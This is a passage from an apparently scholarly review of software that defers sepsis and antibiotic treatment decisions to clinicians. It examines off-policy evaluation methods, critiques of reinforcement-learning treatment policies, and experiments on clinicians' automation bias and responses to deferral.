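| 10 | 1,152 | ±2.3 points |
| 12 | 4,609 | ±1.2 points |
| 15 | 36,872 | ±0.4 points |

The estimates become more precise because the software makes fewer treatment decisions. When it defers all 15 steps, the estimate is very precise but is only the survival rate under current care. A developer who chose settings to get a precise estimate would end up with a system that defers almost everything.

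The calculation also assumes that clinicians would act after a handover as they did in the records. In the records, the doctor who chose the dose at noon had usually followed the patient's treatment since morning. With the software in use, she might take over at noon without knowing why it chose the earlier doses. If such handovers lowered survival by two percentage points, the estimate would be two points too high, and no one could detect the error from the records.

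If the assumption holds, hidden confounding cannot distort the estimate for steps where the software defers, because the recorded choices already reflect whatever the doctor could see, though it can still distort the estimate for steps where the software chooses the treatment.

Deferral also reduces the error caused by a poor estimate of the clinician policy. Suppose that for some patients the true chance of receiving the recommended dose is 60%, but the researchers estimate 50%. Each matching step makes those patients' weights 1.2 times too large. The weights are about 15 times too large after 15 matching steps, but only about 2.5 times too large after five.

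Most studies use *weighted importance sampling*, which divides by the sum of the weights. This keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded outcomes but introduces a bias when few stays match. The usual warning sign is a small *effective sample size*:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size of 1,152 equally weighted stays is 1,152. For 100 stays, one with a weight of 100 and the others with a weight of 1, it is about 4.

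### Filling the gaps with a model

A fitted model can use every hospital stay, including those where the treatment given differed from the policy's recommendation. Researchers can simulate patients with a dynamics model, or use *fitted Q evaluation*, which estimates the value of each treatment in each state by working backwards from recorded outcomes. These estimates vary less than weighted ones, but they rely on extrapolation wherever clinicians seldom chose the recommended treatment.

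Gottesman and colleagues showed how far off the result can be. They used records of 19,275 patients with sepsis and scored survival as 100 and death as −100, discounted by 5% for each four-hour step. The value of the clinicians' treatment, under which 21% of patients died, was about 30. A value of about 50 would mean nobody died. The fitted model's estimate for the learned policy was around 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays.

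An evaluation run entirely inside a fitted model has no protection against this kind of error. In *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022) avoided importance weighting because few patients follow any exact sequence of treatments. They instead built a simulator from the transition probabilities in the records and reported a recovery rate more than 3% above clinicians'. Calling this "superhuman" assumes that real patients would respond as the simulated ones did.

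A *doubly robust* estimate starts from the model's prediction and corrects it using the patients who received the recommended treatment. For a single decision,

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat Q(s_i,\pi)+w_i\big(y_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big],$$

where *y* is the outcome and Q̂ the model's prediction. Suppose the policy recommends a drug for 100 similar patients, and the model predicts 80% survival with it. Clinicians gave it to 20 of them, so each of the 20 has a weight of 5. The model expects 16 to survive, but only 12 do. The correction is 5 × (12 − 16)/100, or −20 percentage points, and the estimate falls to 60%.

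The method is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the model or the weights are right. With very few matches, though, it has the weaknesses of both. If only one of the 100 patients had received the drug, the estimate would be 100% if that patient lived and 0% if not. If nobody had received it, the estimate would be the model's uncorrected 80%.

Gottesman and colleagues tested four versions of importance weighting, two of them doubly robust, on 50 random splits of their data. When they didn't divide by the sum of the weights, the estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of −100 to 100. The weighted doubly robust estimates appeared to show that the learned policy was better than the clinicians, but they partly reflected the model's overestimate of the policy's value, and the advantage vanished when the researchers used weights alone.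 Policies that chose treatments at random or never treated anyone had median estimated values close to those of the other policies, so the method could hardly distinguish good policies from absurd ones.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

Komorowski and colleagues developed the AI Clinician from the records of 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III. They derived a policy from the four-hour transitions between the 750 patient states by *policy iteration*, which alternates between calculating the value of each state and switching to the treatment with the highest value. They evaluated the policy with weighted importance sampling and reported that its value was reliably higher than the clinicians'. In a separate database, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommended ones.

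Lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the policy's advice is weak evidence by itself that the policy helps. A policy of never giving vasopressors would also match the care of many stable patients, who rarely need these drugs and rarely die. Their lower mortality would reflect how ill they were, not the quality of the advice.

Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, found problems with the general approach in the same year. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment and many die, so minimal treatment, which doctors hardly ever try, can look better than the options with known poor results. The AI Clinician guards against this by excluding rare actions.

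They also found that recommendations depended heavily on how patients were grouped. When they repeated the procedure with 100 groups from four different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices, give or take 5 points. With 200 groups, agreement with the original was 14%. A system could defer whenever such re-runs disagreed, but at these rates it would defer most of the time.

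Jeter and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician in 2019. Sun and Tang summarise one of its objections, that four-hour steps may miss rapid changes in a patient's condition. Böck and colleagues list further criticisms, including the system's assumptions about how patients move between states and that its advice is hard to interpret. They also object to the developers' brute-force search for the grouping with the best estimated performance, because such a search can favour a grouping whose estimate is high by luck.

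Later studies confirmed that such policies are fragile. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* found that changing the input features, time step, reward or random seed could substantially alter a learned sepsis policy. *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, reports that many studies omit simple baselines, including random ones, and that learned policies can do worse than these baselines.

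The system in the original AI Clinician study recommended a dose at every step, so the study did not test deferral. The system's published value therefore applies only to a hospital that follows every recommendation.

### Sepsis policies that estimate their own uncertainty

Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, addressed several of these criticisms. Their system chooses among nine treatments every hour, instead of 25 every four hours, so that the records contain more examples of each choice. A model of the heart and circulation helps it infer aspects of the patient's condition that are not measured directly. For each treatment, the system predicts the full distribution of outcomes, and an ensemble trained on bootstrap samples measures model uncertainty. A score combines these two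 estimates with a prediction of what clinicians would do.

The system's uncertainty rose as an example patient deteriorated, which is when deferral might be most useful. But the system always gives the clinician ranked treatments to consider, so the study does not show how patients would fare with deferral. Festor and colleagues' 2021 proof of concept did not estimate the value of deferral either.

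A result from Nanayakkara and colleagues shows how uncertainty can fail as a signal. Their policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Clinicians had given these patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. The researchers point out that families sometimes decide with the doctor to stop intensive treatment, and that the data did not record these decisions. A model can therefore attribute deaths to the absence of vasopressors, even though some patients were not on them because they were already dying.

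The ensemble did not reveal the mistake. The pattern was similar when the researchers allowed vasopressors only if a set percentage of the networks agreed, so a rule that deferred when the networks disagreed would have left many of these decisions to the software.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) treats the lack of comfort-care records as a systematic flaw in intensive-care data. It cites studies in which between 0% and 84% of deaths followed withdrawal of life support. Standard evaluation by mean squared error did not detect the resulting mistakes. Hospitals could reduce the problem by recording when the goal of care changes, and a system could defer automatically from that point.

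### When to start vasopressin

A narrower decision allows a more convincing study. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examines when doctors should add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. In the study, known as OVISS, software decided every hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin. The researchers trained it on records from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, then tested it on records from 628 other patients at those hospitals and 10,217 at 227 other hospitals.

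In the 227 other hospitals, the software would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while clinicians started it in 31%. The software would generally have started it earlier, when patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. Its value, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). The reward combined death with blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose. Among the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the estimated difference was 15 points (interval −48 to 129).

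A second analysis compared hours when clinicians' actions matched the software's recommendation to hours when they did not. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, matching was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). Three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, did worse than clinicians' usual practice.

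The number of hospitals makes this stronger evidence than a test only in Boston would be. But the policy differed greatly from the care in the records. Even when the software recommended vasopressin and clinicians also started it at some point, only 338 of 2,362 patients (14%) received it in the recommended hour.

The result also depended on analysis choices. Reducing the hourly discount factor for later rewards from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. With two-hour time steps, or with equal weights for all parts of the reward, the association was no longer statistically significant.

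Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that hidden confounding could explain the whole result if an unrecorded factor was associated with both agreement and death by a risk ratio of at least 1.46. By the same formula, a ratio of about 1.27 could bring the upper end of the interval to 1. A factor of that size is possible, because the data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it. The researchers call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

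OVISS did not evaluate deferral, but its results suggest trying it for patients for whom the software never recommended vasopressin and for those whom clinicians had already started on the drug within 12 hours. Agreement with the software made no clear difference in either group, so leaving these decisions to clinicians would apparently lose little benefit.

### High scores that depend on few patients

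Sun and Tang's comparison of time steps used 18,377 stays, with about 2,760 held out for testing. Clinicians' care scored 94.09, since about 94% of the patients survived. A policy trained and tested with four-hour steps scored 94.92 (interval 92.53 to 96.73), with an effective sample size of 162. One with one-hour steps scored 95.82 (93.47 to 97.90), with an effective sample size of 48. Both intervals include the clinicians' score, so the apparent advantage of shorter steps is tentative. Shorter steps also make a policy harder to check against records because they reduce the effective sample size.

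Another policy in the study scored 96.88 with an effective sample size of 2.2. During model selection, candidate policies with very small effective sample sizes scored close to 100. This is unsurprising because only 5.9% of patients die. Ten randomly chosen stays have a 54% chance of including no deaths, so a comparison of many candidates will turn up several with perfect scores. Sun and Tang therefore required a minimum effective sample size, but they had to set it by hand.

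The evaluated policy followed the software 90% of the time and the estimated clinician policy the other 10%, to avoid weights of zero. In effect, it deferred at random 10% of the time. Replacing the random choice with a rule based on uncertainty would make it possible to test uncertainty-based deferral with the same data and code.

Their fitted Q estimates look much more precise than the weighted ones, with intervals often less than half a point wide. But some of those intervals do not contain the estimate. For the policy trained and tested with four-hour steps, the estimate is 95.30 and the interval is 95.37 to 95.66. Such narrow intervals are weak evidence that the model has extrapolated correctly.

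The problem persists with far more patients. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated policies for drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, using a registry of 129,000 patients. In one analysis of 44,894 patients, the effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21% of the total. The paper cites 10% as a common minimum for reliable importance weighting. The largest single weight was almost 10¹⁵.

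As a further check, it compared a doubly robust estimate with fitted Q evaluation and accepted a difference of at most 0.02. The difference was 0.055 under the original reward, which failed the check, but only 0.007 after the researchers adjusted the reward for recorded confounding. Agreement between estimators is useful only if they can go wrong separately, but an unrecorded factor can bias both in the same way.

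*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) also uses agreement between estimators to support its results. In this system, a language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes eight treatments, possibly with repeats. A separate numerical model discards those on which its two value estimates disagree too much, then picks the remaining treatment with the highest value. On 500 held-out patients, the doubly robust estimate of the system's value was 0.214 above the clinicians' (interval 0.091 to 0.300), and fitted Q evaluation gave a consistent result.

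But the doubly robust estimate started from the same fitted Q models. Where few recorded treatments match the policy, there is little data to correct those models, so some of the agreement comes from sharing them. The size of the gain is another reason for caution. Survival scores about 1 and death about −1, so a gain of 0.214 means roughly 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients, in a group where only 15 per 100 died. Better doses of fluid and vasopressor alone seem unlikely to prevent about 70% of deaths.

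If all eight proposals exceed the disagreement limit, Pei and colleagues' system still recommends one of them. Deferring would be natural in that case, and the policy's exact probabilities would make the change easy to evaluate.

Formal verification removes the statistical error that comes from estimating a policy's results by simulation. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, studied *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a simplified patient model with 716 clinical states built from the records of about 17,000 patients. His software calculates exact probabilities in this model. Survival in the model is 87.5% under the best possible policy and 63.3% under the worst, and a trained neural network matched the best.

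The network had learned to rely mainly on how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours, which outranked every measure of how ill the patient was in 93.4% of states. So although the policy was optimal in the model, it would probably generalise poorly. Gross notes that the underlying records date from 2001 to 2012, and the benchmark's developers say that nobody should use the benchmark to guide medical practice. Gross did not include deferral, but one could use the same method to calculate how often a handover comes before severe organ failure, at least for patients who behave like those in the model.

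### Antibiotics, where every outcome is known

Some treatment decisions avoid most of these difficulties. When a patient has a urinary tract infection, the laboratory can grow the bacteria and test them against several antibiotics. The results take days, so the doctor has to prescribe before seeing them. But the record later shows which of the tested drugs would have worked, including those the patient never took. Researchers can therefore score any policy by looking up whether the drugs it chooses would have worked, without weights or a patient model.

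Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, used 15,806 samples from 13,682 women treated at two Boston hospitals. The four antibiotics to choose from were two first-line drugs and two broad-spectrum drugs, which work more often but encourage resistance if doctors overuse them. The researchers trained the software on samples from 2007 to 2013 and tested it on 3,941 samples from 2014 to 2016.

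In the test cases, doctors chose a drug that the bacteria resisted 11.9% of the time and a broad-spectrum drug 33.6% of the time. One learned policy lowered these figures to 8.9% and 30.4%. Another chose a broad-spectrum drug only 0.9% of the time and an ineffective drug 10.7% of the time, still less often than doctors did.

The researchers added deferral as a fifth option. Its reward was the one the doctor's actual prescription would have received, plus a bonus λ of between 0 and 0.10. SLTD penalizes each deferral, but this bonus encourages deferral because doctors tend to ignore alerts when they receive too many. The system learns directly from cases in which doctors chose well or badly, so it doesn't need a separate estimate of its own uncertainty.

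The table compares doctors and software on the cases the software kept. The last column is calculated from the two rates and the 3,941 test samples.

| Deferral rate | Fewer ineffective prescriptions | Less broad-spectrum use | Ineffective prescriptions avoided in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.0 points | 20 points | about 43 |
| 85% | 3.1 points | 29 points | about 18 |

The system's advantage per case grew when it deferred more often. Random deferral would have left that advantage about the same, so the system could pick out cases in which doctors were more likely to choose badly. But the total benefit fell by more than half, because the system made far fewer decisions. The policy that never defers, which had an 8.9% rate of ineffective drugs, would have avoided about 118 ineffective prescriptions, though its training may have weighted the two goals differently. In this study, deferral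 mainly concentrated the advice where it helped most and did not produce the best overall result.

This is the most direct test of deferral on real records among the studies here, but it still assumes that doctors would prescribe after a handover as they did before the software existed. It also involves only one decision per infection. No laboratory test can show how a septic patient would have responded to a different sequence of fluid and vasopressor doses, so the result offers little guidance on when to hand over during a long course of treatment.

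### What a study of deferral should report

A study of deferral in sequential treatment has to rely on estimates, but it can report enough for readers to judge them.

- **Effective sample size at each deferral rate.** The absolute number matters as well as the percentage. In the matching example, deferring at 10 of 15 steps leaves 3.1% of the stays, well below the 10% minimum, but those 1,152 stays still give a margin of error of 2.3 points. In a database of 1,000 stays, the same 3.1% would be 31 patients.
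- **Support for the treatments the software recommends when it does not defer.** A good overall figure can hide a few recommendations that clinicians almost never followed. The study should say how many of these there are and for which patients.
- **Several estimators.** At least one should use weights without a fitted model, and the models behind the others should be trained separately. Converting the estimated gain into deaths prevented is a simple further check, and would have exposed the impossible value in Gottesman and colleagues' fitted model.
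- **Results across a range of deferral rates.** These should include the total benefit as well as the benefit per decision, next to random deferral at the same rate. Researchers should choose the thresholds on one group of patients and test them on another.
- **Results for different groups of patients.** Sivaraman and colleagues found their software's apparent weakness in complex cases only because they looked at them separately, counting a patient as complex if a criterion applied in at least 20% of time steps. Such groups need a lot of data. If one patient in ten is complex, the 1,152 matching stays shrink to about 115, and the margin of error for that group rises to about 7 percentage points.

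## Experiments on how clinicians respond to advice, uncertainty and handover

SLTD and the estimates from hospital records both assume that a doctor who receives a handover will decide as doctors did before the software was introduced. But she may have seen the software's earlier advice, and she knows it is offering none now. The old records cannot show how much either affects the dose she chooses, so researchers have to observe clinicians making these decisions.

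### What clinicians do when the software defers

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested deferral in treatment decisions with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes, each with its own standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have several of these conditions at once, so for each case the clinicians decided separately whether to give each of the three treatments.

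Every clinician handled three cases alone, then six with an AI model that scored the likelihood of each cause. For 125 clinicians, the model showed all its scores, including the wrong ones. For the other 134, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the wrong scores. The researchers also withheld some correct scores, about 11% of all those withheld, to imitate an imperfect system. The table covers only the decisions for which a score was withheld or would have been.

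| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Model's score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The columns come from separate statistical models, so they do not fit together exactly. Bad advice lowered accuracy from 62% to 50%, and deferral raised it to 55%. The researchers did not test that five-point gain for significance, and the remaining gap between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant. The change in the type of error is clearer. Deferral brought overtreatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still missed 42 of every 100 needed treatments, a statistically significant increase from 31 when they worked alone.

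Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a deferral on heart failure as a hint that the patient did not have it, although they had all ticked a box confirming that a deferral did not mean this. Or the causes with visible scores may have come to mind more easily than the others. The second explanation applies only when software withholds part of its advice, as a sepsis system would if it recommended a fluid dose but deferred on the vasopressor. SLTD withholds the whole recommendation, so it would avoid the second problem but not the first.

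Missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used decision-support software, and by 2 points among the 78 who had. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to separate these factors.

In the earlier example of 1,000 treatment decisions, deferral broke even when clinicians corrected 55% of the harmful plans they received, which is their accuracy after a deferral in this experiment. If they corrected 62%, their accuracy when working alone, the net score would be about +6. A hospital that estimated the benefit from old records of clinicians working alone would therefore expect a small gain, but deferral would only break even.

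Real systems would also select cases less accurately than this study did. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, so nearly nine in ten withheld scores were wrong, whereas only 40% of the plans handed over in that example were harmful. Clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the difference between working alone and working with the model.

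An earlier experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people recruited online, who were not clinicians, whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. An AI model had deferred on all 80 photographs. Each photograph came with no message, a statement that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the statement and the prediction.

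People were right 61.9% of the time when they were told only that the model had deferred, and 58.4% when they were told nothing. Bondi and colleagues think the message may have made them concentrate harder. Seeing the prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. The model was right on half of the photographs. Showing its prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People already did fairly well on the photographs that the model classified correctly, so correct predictions had less room to improve accuracy.

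This suggests that a deferring system should say that it is deferring and hide the dose it would have chosen. But Bondi and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for other tasks, and Jabbour and colleagues' results support that warning. The photographs required one yes-or-no answer, with no other advice on the screen to distract from it.

Experiments on deferral in treatment decisions are still rare. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment saw each patient at only one point in time. None of the experiments described here had a doctor take over a patient whom software had already been treating for hours, the situation SLTD is meant for.

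### How advice changes the dose

Nagendran and colleagues measured how far on-screen advice shifts prescriptions. Working on a computer, 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients with sepsis. Depending on the patient, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI Clinician's dose, or that dose explained by a list of the patient features that had influenced it most.

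Doctors who saw the AI's dose prescribed fluids at rates that differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those of doctors without advice. The average difference was 85 ml an hour for doctors who also saw the explanation. Both differences were statistically significant, but the 70 ml an hour difference for doctors who saw other doctors' doses was not. Vasopressor doses differed by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. Over four hours, a difference of 90 ml an hour adds up to 360 ml, enough to move many prescriptions into the next of Sun and Tang's dose bands.

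Doses also varied more between doctors when the recommended dose was higher than what doctors usually gave, and less when it was lower. A clinician policy estimated from old records could therefore be wrong about both the typical dose and the spread around it. Nobody knows the right dose for these patients, so the experiment cannot show whether the advice improved care.

Doctors can reject advice that is clearly dangerous. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) placed 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, working monitors, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and prescribed before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers had invented the recommendations. Four were safe, and two were unsafe, with extreme under- or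 overdoses. The researchers then asked whether the physician would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's headline figure of 92% includes unsafe cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. By that count, about 6 of the 76 unsafe doses would have gone ahead unchallenged. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior physicians in 28%. In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse followed a script to argue against the physician's decision, and persuaded two junior physicians to let the dose go ahead.

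The 29% matters more where unsafe advice is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe. At these rates, physicians would stop about 42 of them, along with 276 safe ones. They might have good reasons to prefer a different dose in some of those 276 cases, since "safe" did not mean best. But if the software's doses were better on average, much of its benefit would be lost. Deferral could reduce that loss only if it made physicians more willing to accept the remaining recommendations. Neither this experiment nor Jabbour and colleagues' measured whether it does.

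Festor and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme doses may make physicians look better at catching errors than they are. The 19 physicians whose eye movements were tracked looked at the AI screen more often after an unsafe recommendation, but they did not look more often at the AI's explanations, the chart or the monitor.

Doctors are more likely to miss less obvious errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% among those who received error-free advice from a language model and 73.3% among those whose advice contained errors. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports a web-based experiment with dermatologists, in which accuracy rose by 3% with correct advice and fell by 7% with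 incorrect advice. Deferral is therefore most useful for recommendations that are wrong but plausible, because doctors already catch most of the outrageous ones.

### Learning from patients who contradict the software

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors notice bad advice over time when they see what happens after each treatment, as they do on a ward. They ran two online experiments with 105 and 118 people who said they were physicians. Each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

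In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". Physicians gave the drug to 89% of patients with that label but only 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50. Their average rating was 70 for the labelled patients and 51 for the others. Their trust in AI made no measurable difference.

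When physicians followed the labels, the labels appeared correct. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, because more of the first group got the drug. Physicians had to compare treated patients across the two groups to see that the labels were uninformative. Hospital records collected while software is in use could bias a dynamics model in the same way if they omitted the software's advice.

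That cannot be the whole explanation, because the second experiment removed the difference. The drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47, respectively, when the correct rating was 0.

The experiments probably exaggerate the problem. The physicians had no history, test results or knowledge of the disease to check the label against, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues accept that relying on it may have been sensible given how little the physicians knew. But deferral sends doctors the cases with the weakest evidence, and they may be slow to learn from experience in those cases too.

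### Stating how reliable the software is

A system that keeps its advice on the screen can also show how much to trust it. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing this in an experiment with 272 US adults recruited online, who were not clinicians. After ten practice cases, each participant predicted whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year, with or without predictions from a model that was right 80% of the time.

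| What participants saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the model's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Overall accuracy is a single figure for all cases, so it can't help anyone decide which predictions to reject. The group that saw confidence scores did best, but its gain was modest. It averaged 33 correct answers out of 40, and copying every prediction would have scored 32 (80%).

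*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) applies these results to physicians and recommends showing the AI's accuracy on similar past cases, which it describes as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original results do not support that claim. When the model was wrong and its accuracy on similar cases was misleadingly high, participants shown that accuracy followed the model more often than those shown only its prediction. They followed it slightly less often than those shown confidence scores, but that difference was not statistically significant.

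Treatment software would also struggle to produce such a figure, because the right treatment for past septic shock cases is not known. With incomes, the right answer is known for every past case, so the model's record on similar people can be counted. Treatment software could count how many similar patients received the recommended dose, but that would measure the amount of evidence, not the quality of the advice.

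In a skin cancer screening task, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) found that people adjusted their reliance on the AI better when its calibrated uncertainty was shown as a frequency, such as "7 out of 10 cases like this", than when it was shown as a percentage, such as "70%". Showing calibrated uncertainty was not enough by itself.

### Little data or an unpredictable patient

Joshi and colleagues propose that SLTD show a clinician who takes over how much of the uncertainty comes from limited data and how much from the randomness of outcomes. The distinction could be useful. If the software has data on few similar patients, the clinician has reason to rely on her own knowledge or call a specialist. If patients like this one respond unpredictably, she might choose a treatment that is easy to reverse and check on the patient sooner. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, most clinical systems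 combine both kinds of uncertainty into a single confidence score, and clinicians often misread or ignore displays of uncertainty.

In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians with authority to prescribe, three-quarters of them physicians, about software that prescribes by itself but passes uncertain cases to a clinician. In one scenario, several treatments had good evidence and none was clearly best. In the other, the software had data on too few similar cases. Clinicians said they would want different things in the two scenarios.

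For the ambiguous case, 71.0% of respondents wanted to see the competing options with confidence scores, and 15.3% wanted only the clinical data, with no recommendation. When the software had too little data, 36.9% wanted the options and 46.9% wanted no recommendation. About 60% thought the two cases called for fundamentally different approaches. Most respondents came from a single university hospital system.

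These are preferences, and none of the respondents treated a patient using either display. What clinicians want may not be what would help them. In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to how closely they followed the explained advice. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, participants did worse when they saw an uncertain prediction from the model, yet 71% of the surveyed clinicians asked to see roughly that in the ambiguous case.

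Two other studies show that the effect depends on the display. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026), an estimate of model uncertainty carried useful information about chest X-rays, but its value to the decision-makers, which were AI agents and not doctors, depended on how the system communicated it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes an experiment in which people received advice from a language model with different levels of detail about its uncertainty. One structured display made them less likely to follow links or search the web to check the answer. A detailed breakdown could similarly give doctors the impression that the software has already checked the answer.

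SLTD's breakdown has its own problems. Outcome randomness accounted for most of the variance in both of Joshi and colleagues' example courses, so a message based on the larger share would have given "unpredictable patient" as the cause both times, even if limited data had tipped the decision. The label can also be wrong, because unrecorded excess fluid makes a patient's response appear random in the model. A doctor who reads "unpredictable patient" might then stop looking for a cause that she could have found by examining the patient.

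The labels also don't give the actual reason for the deferral, because SLTD's rule can favour the clinician under either kind of uncertainty. A plain count, such as "9 similar patients received this dose", would be easier to check and harder to misread. To find out whether any of these messages helps, researchers could give clinicians the same deferred cases, randomly vary only the stated reason, and compare the treatments they choose and the further checks they order.

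### Loss of skill and fatigue

The experiments so far lasted an hour or less, but some effects of deferral would take months to appear. If four doctors shared the 120 daily dosing decisions in the earlier example, each would make 30. If the system deferred only 10% of those decisions to them, each would make three, mostly in cases where the evidence is poor. Doctors who rarely treat routine patients may become worse at recognising unusual ones.

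The best evidence is still the decline among endoscopists that Emanuel et al. cited. But endoscopists look for abnormalities, so the finding may not apply to dosing, and these endoscopists were using AI advice rather than receiving deferred cases. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported in October that hospitals were already introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement.

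One possible safeguard is to hand over some routine decisions to doctors at random. This would give them practice and provide new data on how they treat ordinary patients, which SLTD needs if their skills change. But in the example of 1,000 decisions, handing over another 50 of the 800 that the detector did not flag would lower the net score from 36 to about 22, not counting any benefit from the practice.

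There is less evidence on whether frequent handovers tire clinicians. Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to rate each case's difficulty on a four-point scale. The average was 1.17 when they worked alone, 1.20 when they saw all the model's scores and 1.27 when it deferred. Deferral may make the same case feel harder, but the difference is small, and the researchers did not test it for statistical significance. Each clinician received deferrals in only three cases during a survey of about 20 minutes, whereas SLTD made 38 handovers a day in the diabetes simulation.

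In Boominathan and colleagues' antibiotic study, doctors received fewer alerts when the system deferred more often. With a system that makes treatment decisions itself, more deferral would mean more interruptions, because each handover interrupts a doctor. A useful study would follow the same clinicians over many shifts at several deferral rates, recording how long they take and how often they miss a needed treatment late in a shift.

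### What a simulated ward leaves out

Written cases let researchers show many clinicians the same patient, but that patient never changes, whereas a doctor treating a real patient can give some fluid, watch the blood pressure for half an hour and adjust. Festor and colleagues' simulated ward added a nurse and a body to examine, but clinicians still made only one round of decisions per patient, without time pressure, and had to specify exact hourly doses. Intensive-care doctors more often set a blood pressure target and let the nurse adjust the dose within limits, so a handover on a ward would involve at least two people.

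The software in these experiments was also wrong unusually often. A third of the recommendations in Festor and colleagues' study were unsafe, and half of the AI-assisted cases in Jabbour and colleagues' study included a score that the system would withhold. Researchers need many errors to measure how clinicians respond to them. But a doctor who has just seen a dangerous recommendation may be more alert to the next one than a doctor who has seen 200 good ones in a row, so physicians may catch a smaller share of errors on a ward with reliable software than they did in these experiments.

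These experiments also cannot measure survival. Jabbour and colleagues could score treatments against diagnoses that several physicians had made from the full records. There is no such reference answer for fluid and vasopressor doses, and a simulation can show only that a dose changed or that most specialists would consider it unsafe.

A simulated ward could still test the assumption behind the estimates from records. Every scenario would start at noon with the same patient, the same readings and the same doses since morning. Experimenters would tell half of the doctors that a colleague had chosen those doses, and the other half that software had chosen them and was now deferring. Any difference between the two groups' noon doses would be an effect of the handover.

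## Prospective trials, safety cases and the rules for clinical use

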